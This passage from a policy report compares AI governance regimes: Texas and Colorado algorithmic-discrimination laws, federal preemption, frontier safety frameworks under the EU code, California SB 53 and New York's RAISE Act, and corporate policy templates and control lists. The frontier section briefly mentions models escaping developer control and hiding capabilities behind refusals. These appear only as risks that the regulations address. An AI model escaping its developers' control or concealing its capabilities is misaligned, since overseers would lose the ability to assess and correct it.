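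Suppose a manager at a Dallas employer sets the screening software to reject everyone over 55, against company policy, and an internal review discovers it. To use the defence, the employer would have to show that it substantially complied with a framework, but the act's definitions do not explain what substantial compliance means. A court could count how many of the relevant actions in the Generative AI Profile the employer had taken, or ask whether it had a sensible process for choosing among them. The second approach is closer to how NIST intended organisations to use the profile.

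On either approach, the employer would need records from before the discovery. These might cover the actions it had adopted, its reasons for omitting others, its test results, and the plan for the review that found the problem. A practitioner quoted in SecureWorld's *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill* advises companies to list their uses of AI, align with the main NIST framework and be ready to show regulators their work. This is good advice, but it does not settle how much alignment would count as substantial compliance.

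The profile is also an odd choice for software that only ranks applicants, because NIST wrote it for systems that generate content. The employer would probably do better with the main NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, which should both qualify as recognised frameworks.

Montana has taken a third approach. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a deployer whose AI system controls critical infrastructure to write a risk-management policy that considers the NIST framework, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognised framework. This is a weaker requirement than having to comply with the guidance.

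### The federal challenge and the end of Colorado's act

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were promoting language to block the enforcement of state AI laws through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). On 11 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the US attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

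An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute, but it can make the statute expensive to keep through lawsuits and lost funding. Abbott had anticipated the funding risk when he signed the Texas act, writing that if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding.

The order named only one state AI law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). By then the state had already postponed its act once, from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case later that month. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the department argued the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of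 equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics. The department did not rely on pre-emption.

No court ruled on that argument. Both plaintiffs and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked the court to pause the case because legislators might replace the act. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until 14 days after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

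Colorado already wanted to revise its AI act, and xAI's lawsuit, which the Justice Department joined, probably made it more urgent to finish. Polis and Weiser had both criticised the act for adding to a "state-by-state patchwork", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, and a working group that Polis set up had drafted changes before xAI sued. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to wider worries about overregulation, which had led the EU to delay parts of its own law.

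The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 act was still law when its start date of 30 June passed. This has had little practical effect, because only Weiser can enforce the act and he said he would not, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

### What survived in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* removes the framework protections. It mentions neither NIST nor ISO, and it offers no defence or presumption to a company that follows a recognised framework. It also removes most of the obligations those protections applied to, including the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments.

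The new act mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions. The screening firm must give employers a description of the software's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and instructions for monitoring it. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the software, which it can do through a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then correct false data and ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to reverse the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. Both companies must keep records for at least three years.

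Neither company has to test for bias under the new act. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the act removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Existing discrimination law still applies, and a court must divide the fault between developer and deployer. With limited exceptions, a contract cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. These rules give the screening firm a financial reason to look for bias.

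The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation he considers curable before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. The cure period partly replaces the old defence, but a company with no risk framework gets the same 60 days as one with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

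Colorado's new act no longer recognises voluntary AI frameworks, but it still recognises some sector-specific laws, whose notices already go to the people affected. A lender need not send a separate notice if the one required by federal credit law also satisfies Colorado's rules. Many schools can use their existing procedures for student records, and insurers already subject to a state law on algorithms count as compliant for their insurance business.

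The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His office has indicated that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this promise is not binding and that parts of the October draft differ needlessly from similar federal and state rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the date their duties take effect.

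### The federal position in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The White House had proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state law. A court would have to decide, because an agency's policy statement does not normally bind anyone outside the agency.

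The main federal bills come from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, also still a bill, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but would not affect state rules for deployers and users. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Trahan proposed a further change that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one.

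Under that text, an employer's duties to rejected applicants in Colorado would remain in force. The screening firm's duty to warn employers about known risks might not, because a court could classify it as risk transparency. The Texas ban on intentional discrimination seems to fall outside all three areas. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard could follow (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

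### Do shared references make laws converge?

| | Colorado, 2024 | Texas, 2025 | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Discriminatory treatment or impact | Intentional discrimination and other listed misuse | Unexplained automated decisions |
| Main duty | Use reasonable care | Do not develop or deploy AI for banned purposes | Give notice, keep records and offer human review |
| Frameworks named | NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, other recognised ones | NIST Generative AI Profile, other recognised ones | None |
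| Use of the framework | Test of a reasonable programme; part of a defence | Part of one version of a defence | None |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general; licensing agencies can add sanctions | State attorney general |

Colorado's 2024 act and the Texas act define an AI system in the same words, which closely follow the OECD's definition. Colorado required impact assessments to include nearly the same information that the Texas attorney general can demand after a consumer complains, such as the system's purpose, inputs, performance metrics and monitoring. The screening firm could therefore have prepared one file for both states.

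Neither similarity depends on the reference to NIST, however, because legislators could have copied the definition and the list without naming any framework. At most, the reference made the evidence more alike, by encouraging companies in both states to keep similar risk-management records. It did not bring the duties closer together, since Colorado required care to prevent unintended discrimination and the other state bans only intentional discrimination. Even the shared evidence depended on both legislatures keeping the reference, and Colorado's has now dropped it.

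The laws also differ in which people and systems they cover. Colorado's new act treats job applicants as consumers. Texas excludes people acting in an employment context from its definition of a consumer, so a rejected applicant may not be able to use the attorney general's complaint form, even though the ban on discrimination protects applicants. California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's act both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different", and many systems may fall outside California's rules. California and New York also have separate laws for developers of the most advanced models.

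Colorado and Texas both leave enforcement of their AI laws to the attorney general, bar private lawsuits under those laws, and normally allow 60 days to correct a violation. But each attorney general acts independently, and neither has to accept the other's conclusion that a company has fixed its software.

No court appears to have ruled on either state's framework defence. Colorado's attorney general never brought a case in which a company could have used the 2024 defence, which will be removed from the statute in January. In Texas, companies can end many disputes during the 60-day period, so a judge may not decide for some time what substantial compliance with the NIST profile means.

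## Rules for developers of the most advanced models

Separate frameworks cover the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. These frameworks do not apply to the job-screening firm, which might build its software on one of these models but does not train one. They address harm on a much larger scale than biased hiring, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

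The main document is a frontier safety framework, in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Companies wrote the first ones voluntarily. California law now requires them, New York and Illinois will soon, and the EU expects one from every developer that signs its code of practice.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework starts with risk domains, the kinds of severe harm the developer will look for. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the frameworks of 12 companies. The most common domains were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

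For each domain, most developers set capability thresholds, the abilities at which a model would need stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The developer then evaluates whether a model has reached a threshold. For example, it might give biology students harmless planning tasks, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. It should also test a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide what the model can do.

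If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Some prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Others limit what users can do with the model, for instance by blocking dangerous requests or giving access only to vetted customers. Many frameworks commit the developer to delaying a release if the safeguards are not good enough.

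The company itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code that covers severe risks, a developer must also state whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision. A developer can meet the chapter's rules on responsibility by giving oversight to a board committee, and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. This reduces the conflict of interest, but the company still makes the decision. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis of the rules and a detailed checklist.

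### From company policies to law

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published its first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more made the same promise later. Twelve had published theirs by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

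California first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

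The result was SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators wrote in the act that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. They therefore made the practice a legal duty.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack, but it describes these duties only broadly. Independent experts spent nine months drafting a code of practice that explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta did not, so it has to show by other means that it complies. The duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The EU's AI Office can now demand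 information, examine models or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026.

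### What the companies' frameworks share

METR looked for nine elements in the 12 frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
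| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to reveal a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a firm from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has only four, and its framework focuses on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination rather than catastrophes.

The three elements that all 12 companies share are among the easiest to promise. A company can commit to some form of oversight and to periodic updates without limiting what it releases. Conditions for halting development could cost it a great deal of money, and a third of the companies have set none.

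According to CSIS, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several company frameworks with the EU's code in 2025 and found considerable alignment. Some of this alignment is unsurprising, because developers already had their own frameworks when they commented on drafts of the code.

### The EU, California and New York side by side

METR's comparison (2026) and the texts of the two state laws show how the requirements differ. The laws are *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) and the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate).

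| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Calculations used to train the model | More than 10²⁵, with exceptions | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Developer's yearly revenue | No threshold | More than $500 million for most duties | More than $500 million for most duties |
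| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; any others the developer identifies | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from help with such weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or loss of control | As in California |
| Publication | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework, and a report with each new model; redactions allowed | As in California, but the framework must be "in detail" |
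| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations is subject to the full EU duties unless the AI Office exempts it, but has no duties under either state law. CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that in May 2026 about 15 notable models fell between the two thresholds and only three, from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the higher one.

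The state laws probably cover more developers than those estimates suggest, because they count the calculations used for later fine-tuning and apply as soon as a developer starts training a large enough model. METR treats Google and Anthropic as covered too. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

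The laws also differ in what counts as an incident. If thieves copy a model's weights but nobody is hurt, a developer that signed the EU code must report the theft within five days of learning about it. The same developer might not have to report it in California or New York, where the theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. The EU duty may be legally weaker than it looks, however. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers AI systems rather than models. The Commission used guidelines and the code, neither of which is binding, to extend the definition to breaches of a model's security.

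If a developer loses control of a model and someone dies as a result, all three sets of rules require a report. New York allows 72 hours, the EU allows ten days to report a death, and California allows 15 days. These deadlines do not conflict, because a developer could prepare one report within 72 hours and send it to all three authorities.

The EU's regulator gets more information than American officials do, though the public may get less. A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework and a report on each model. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The signatory only has to publish summaries, and only where they help to assess or reduce risk. In California, anyone can read the framework online, but the report on a new model only has to summarise the risk assessments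 and their results. Large developers also send state officials a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

The penalties differ most. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a single violation in California. In both states, these fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A smaller company that trains a very large model must still report critical incidents, but it can't be fined under that section for failing to do so.

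### Can one document serve several regimes?

A developer could use much the same framework in California and New York. Both laws list the same ten subjects, from capability thresholds to the risks of internal use, although New York requires more detail. Both let a developer include its report on a new model in a system card, a document that many companies already publish with each release.

To use the framework in the EU as well, the developer would have to add some material, such as an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. It could then send the full text to the AI Office and publish a redacted version for the American states. A template from METR (2025) labels clauses with the provision of the code or the AI Act they come from, which would help a developer track what the EU requires.

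It is unclear whether any developer relies on one document for all three. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that put everything in one document would risk a fine there for missing a target it had set only to satisfy the EU. Its lawyers may therefore prefer a short document containing only firm commitments, with more ambitious plans elsewhere.

Officials have little scope to rely on one another's work either. California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. New York has a similar provision but still requires copies of the reports. Neither law provides for accepting reports filed with the EU or another state.

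### The place of the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 play only a small role in these rules. Both state laws require a developer to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards" and industry best practices into its framework. A developer could cite NIST or ISO/IEC 42001, but unlike the Texas law, neither law's operative text names them or gives any protection for following them. The EU's code allows developers to rely on international standards only to the extent that those standards cover the code's provisions.

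ISO/IEC 42001 covers few of those provisions. A certificate can show that a developer assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks, which the code also requires, but the standard does not require an assessment of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The NIST framework has the same limitation.

NIST has more influence through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. CSIS reports that the centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. These agreements are voluntary, and the centre cannot block a release.

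### Convergence, or only shared headings?

These rules may be the clearest case of convergence in AI governance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using "the same core regulatory template". CSIS compared nine frameworks, including the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic, and found that all of them have developers write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the risks and reduce them. Some of the nine are bills that never became law, and Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence legislators, so they are not nine independent decisions to do the same thing.

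New York's law is better evidence of convergence in Knill's sense because its text became more similar to California's over time. An earlier version selected models partly by training cost and had a separate category for small models that learn from larger ones. The final version dropped both and adopted California's thresholds. CSIS thinks the wider agreement came from many of the same companies, experts and campaigners working on several texts at once, not from other governments copying the EU. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's code.

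However, rules with the same headings can set different thresholds. In the frameworks that METR compared, a model that gives expert biologists meaningful help with a new kind of threat but is no use to beginners would reach Microsoft's "high" level. It would not reach OpenAI's "high" level, which concerned help to beginners, and it would reach OpenAI's "critical" level only if the threat was highly dangerous. The laws also differ. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, so it may not include an attack in which a criminal directs the model at every step. The EU's category of cyber offence has no such limit.

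Another objection is that companies can revise their own terms. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision does not prove that a company is weakening its commitments, because a framework needs updates to stay useful as models quickly improve. But California's law does little to stop a company from lowering its standards. The company must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, though the new terms can be less strict than the old ones.

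The EU's code of practice restricts revisions more tightly. A signatory's framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art", with measurable thresholds and a safety margin for errors in its tests. The AI Office can challenge a framework that falls short, though it has had enforcement powers only since August. But the code does not set the thresholds, and what counts as state of the art may depend partly on what the leading companies choose to do.

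Outsiders also need a way to find out whether a developer keeps its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). METR notes that these developers must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

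Audits reasonably address the worry that companies will ignore their frameworks, but not the worry that they will write weak ones. METR explains that the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. ISO/IEC 42001 audits have much the same gap. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards. Common standards could give evaluators an external threshold to test against, if governments and developers could agree on one.

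## Corporate policy templates and sector control lists

Most companies that use AI need more ordinary documents than a frontier safety framework, and they can start from a template. A typical set consists of:

- a policy on how staff may use AI;
- an inventory, or register, of the organisation's AI systems;
- a committee or official who approves the riskier ones;
- a questionnaire for judging the risk of a proposed use;
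- contract terms for suppliers.

The *AI policy guide and template* (2026) from the Australian government's National AI Centre shows how most of these parts fit together. Suppose an employer adopts the template and wants to use the job-screening software. Someone first screens the proposal and classes it as normal, elevated or prohibited. A named person becomes accountable for the software, and staff assess its risks and test it. If the software is high-risk, a governance committee must approve it. The employer records the approved software in its register, and a compliance monitor checks that the risk assessment took place.

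The template is a few pages long and aligns with the six practices in the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), such as measuring risks and maintaining human control. That guidance is the first update to Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard and draws on national and international ethics principles, according to the Analysis & Policy Observatory's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025). A small charity that fills in the template may therefore adopt ideas from these documents without having read them.

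### One template, clause by clause

The GovAI Coalition is a group of American public agencies that share AI policies and forms. It began when San José asked suppliers about privacy and data use and found them reluctant to answer, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies came to the first meeting in November 2023, and the coalition now has more than 600 members.

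The GovAI Coalition's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) is a template that any agency can adapt. It cites an outside source for only one clause, the definition of AI. Readers have to infer the likely origin of most other clauses from their wording or from the coalition's other documents.

| Clause | What it requires | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Apply the policy to machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions | A US federal statute, which the template cites |
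| Guiding principles | Uphold eight principles, such as privacy and equity | Six of the eight resemble NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI |
| Roles | Name a chief AI officer; involve the security, privacy, legal and purchasing offices | Existing management of public-sector IT |
| AI review | Assess the risk of AI systems | The NIST framework |
| Supplier documents | Have suppliers complete an "AI FactSheet" | Earlier disclosure forms, including one from IBM |
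| Contract terms | Make contractors accept the agency's AI requirements | The coalition's own model agreement |
| Prohibited uses | Ban six uses, such as social scoring | Mainly the EU AI Act |
| Incidents | Follow a response plan and report harm | The coalition's own model plan |
| Retirement | Stop using a system that no longer benefits residents | Probably NIST's Govern function |
| Public records | Keep and disclose records | State or local law |
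| Violations | Discipline staff; seek damages from suppliers | Employment and contract law |

The coalition's companion handbook, the City of San José's *AI Policy Manual*, makes the review clause's link to NIST explicit by telling agencies to align their approach to risk with the NIST framework.

The European origin of the bans is more surprising. One of them covers "Cognitive behavioral manipulation of people or specific vulnerable groups". Except for the American spelling of "behavioral", the European Parliament's *EU AI Act* page uses the same phrase to summarise the EU's ban. The template's ban on emotion analysis is broader than the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, because it applies wherever the agency uses AI. However, an agency can delete any of these bans. In a comment on the 2024 version, the City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, a drafter tells agencies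 to replace the sample bans with their own list.

The 2024 version also credited its definition of an "AI system", in a footnote, to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2025 template keeps the definition word for word but drops the footnote. Its glossary adds a second, looser definition that covers any process that automatically generates outputs, which might include a simple payroll formula. The Australian template expressly excludes spreadsheet formulas.

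A policy can also borrow another framework's terms but apply different rules. The manual sorts systems into low, medium and high risk, much as the EU does, but an example it gives of medium risk is a model that evaluates loan applications and leaves the final decision to a loan officer. Under the EU AI Act, credit scoring is high-risk even if a person makes that decision. An agency that copied the manual's categories could not assume they would match a European supplier's.

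### From an outcome to a checkable item

Policy templates leave most of the details to the organisation. Control lists are much longer and break general outcomes into items someone can check.

The US Treasury released one for banks, insurers and investment firms on 19 February 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026). The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework comes from the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, and more than 100 financial organisations helped develop it. It is voluntary. It keeps the structure of the NIST framework and adds 230 control objectives, about three for each NIST subcategory. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) traces one of them from top to bottom:

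| Level | Content, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Function: Govern | The organisation has a culture of risk management |
| Category 1 | Its policies and procedures for AI risk are in place and work |
| Subcategory 1.1 | It understands, manages and documents legal requirements for AI |
| Control objective 1.1.1 | It identifies and monitors the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply, builds them into its procedures, and checks compliance as they change |

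An auditor would struggle to test whether a bank has a culture of risk management. Under the control objective, the auditor could ask for the bank's list of applicable laws and an example of a procedure it changed because of a new law. Other objectives produce similar evidence. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) highlights several for lawyers, including writing an acceptable-use policy for AI, choosing suppliers against security and privacy criteria, and monitoring whether suppliers keep to their contracts.

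A reference guide of more than 400 pages gives five sample controls and four examples of good evidence for each objective, for a total of 1,150 controls and 920 examples of evidence. KPMG warns that these are illustrations and may not satisfy a regulator or an auditor.

A bank first completes a questionnaire on matters such as how much its business depends on AI and how sensitive its data are. Its answers place it at one of four stages, with 21 objectives at the first and all 230 at the last. The approach is sensible for a credit union that has barely begun to use AI. But each institution classifies itself, and it has a reason to prefer a lower stage because there are fewer objectives to meet.

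Like the NIST framework, the list leaves most of the substance to the user. A bank could satisfy the item calling for an acceptable-use policy with one that permits almost anything. The list may still become more than a suggestion, because Lowenstein Sandler expects state regulators to look to guidance like this for emerging best practice.

### Whom the documents serve

These documents are mostly for people inside organisations. A GovAI Coalition starter guide recommends the AI policy for leaders, the FactSheet and model contract for procurement and legal staff, and the incident plan for cybersecurity staff. The Australian template covers volunteers and board members as well as employees, so it suits charities and small firms without a compliance department.

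Much of their purpose is to give customers, auditors or regulators grounds for confidence. The National AI Centre's *Create an AI policy* page lists easier audits among the reasons to have a policy. KPMG presents the financial list as a way to build confidence among regulators, customers and internal stakeholders. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* mentions consumer protection but also says the list should support faster and wider adoption of AI.

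The templates include provisions for people affected by AI systems, usually with qualifications. Under the Australian template, organisations should inform them "where appropriate" and help them contest outcomes "where relevant". The GovAI manual goes further, probably because public agencies answer to voters. It directs agencies to publish an inventory of their AI systems, along with the completed impact forms and FactSheets, and to consult residents about systems that pose significant risks. But an internal policy does not normally give a rejected job applicant any rights against the employer, which would have to come from a law such as Colorado's 2026 act.

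### Questions and contracts for suppliers

An employer usually cannot see how a supplier built its software, so it sets requirements for the supplier through questions and contract terms. Under the GovAI template, the purchasing office makes each supplier complete the FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and bias. Contractors must also accept the agency's AI requirements, and violating them can be a breach of contract. A Carnegie Endowment publication (2024), one of whose authors worked for San José, called the FactSheet and the model contract the two most important documents for reforming how agencies buy AI.

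The manual also allows an agency to start a new review when a supplier releases a new version of its product. If the screening firm replaced its model, an agency could review the product again without waiting for the firm's next ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, has a more detailed version for cloud-based AI. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 control objectives in 18 domains and a 320-question questionnaire based on them. Separate guidance covers model providers, companies that build applications on those models, and their customers. The screening firm could answer for its application and send the questions about the underlying model to its developer. It could then file its answers in the alliance's registry or pay for an outside audit.

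Such questionnaires work only if suppliers give useful answers. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed GovAI FactSheets and interviewed 19 suppliers and officials. Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for. Twenty-two FactSheets received the lowest score on training data, for answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number.

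The interviews help explain why. Because the coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, some suppliers treated the form as advertising, and others feared that competitors would read their answers. Some could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about its training data. The screening firm could well be in this position, and a stricter contract with the employer would not give it information that the model's developer keeps secret.

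Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use FactSheets to start a conversation and rely on audits or trials for the technical assessment. They studied answers that suppliers gave voluntarily to American public agencies and expected to become public. A bank might learn more from a confidential questionnaire, especially if it refused to buy without proper answers.

### Common practice and commercial interest

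The case for templates is that they spread reasonable habits with little effort. A town with one IT manager is unlikely to write a good AI policy from scratch, and a supplier benefits if 600 agencies ask the same 23 questions. Independent lists also tend to agree on the basics. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) compared three lists of the risks of using generative AI for software development, from McKinsey, the MindForge consortium, and UK Finance with Accenture. All three included copyright and other intellectual-property problems, security, explainability, data leaks, and accountability for third parties.

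One reason three lists exist despite this agreement is that frameworks help to sell services. KPMG contributed to the financial-services list and now invites banks to "Work with authors behind the Framework", offering to find gaps in their controls and help fill them. In *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026), FTI Consulting calls the same voluntary list "a new regulatory sheriff". On its *Download Free AI Governance Policy Template* page, FairNow promises alignment with ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the NIST framework. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Acceptable Use Policy* runs to 35 pages and cites six frameworks. The company estimates that a customer can put it into effect in three to five hours, which may be enough time to replace the placeholders but is hardly enough to decide who will approve what.

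Consultancies and vendors have a commercial reason to publish a new framework where a few additions to an old one would do, and to make voluntary guidance sound compulsory. That doesn't make their controls wrong. People who know how to write controls often make a living from it, and the financial-services list is free. Saxton, also a consultant, advises organisations to extend their existing AI policy and risk register, because a second register would leave the board without a single view of its risks, but this advice appears on a page promoting Saxton's own control framework.

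Copying a policy is also much easier than carrying it out. In the GovAI FactSheet, many suppliers left the field for their responsible AI strategy blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress. Automation could widen the gap between paperwork and practice. Tirupathi and colleagues at IBM built a tool that fills in a risk questionnaire from a description of the proposed use, then asks a person to check the answers. This could save hours of work, but if the person approves the form without reading it, it does not show that anyone considered the risks.

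### Whether staff follow the policies

Many organisations endorse good AI practice without having adopted it. The law firm Maddocks reports that in a 2025 Australian survey, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put responsible practices in place.

Where policies do exist, many employees break them. In a 2026 survey of 1,250 office workers at large companies, commissioned by the software company PagerDuty, 66% said they had used AI tools they believed their employer's policy prohibited. HR Dive reports that in a 2025 survey by the security-training company Anagram, 45% of workers said they had used banned AI tools and 40% said they would knowingly break a policy to finish a task faster. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the answers are self-reported and both companies could benefit from employers' worries about unauthorized AI use.

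Employers are partly to blame for the use of unapproved AI tools, and a policy template can do little if managers ignore it. Fortune (2026) reports that 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for using unapproved AI, while only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy and 34% did not know which tools their employer had approved. The Journal of Accountancy reports another survey in which 57% of employees who shared possibly sensitive information with unapproved tools said their managers knew about and supported their use of those tools.

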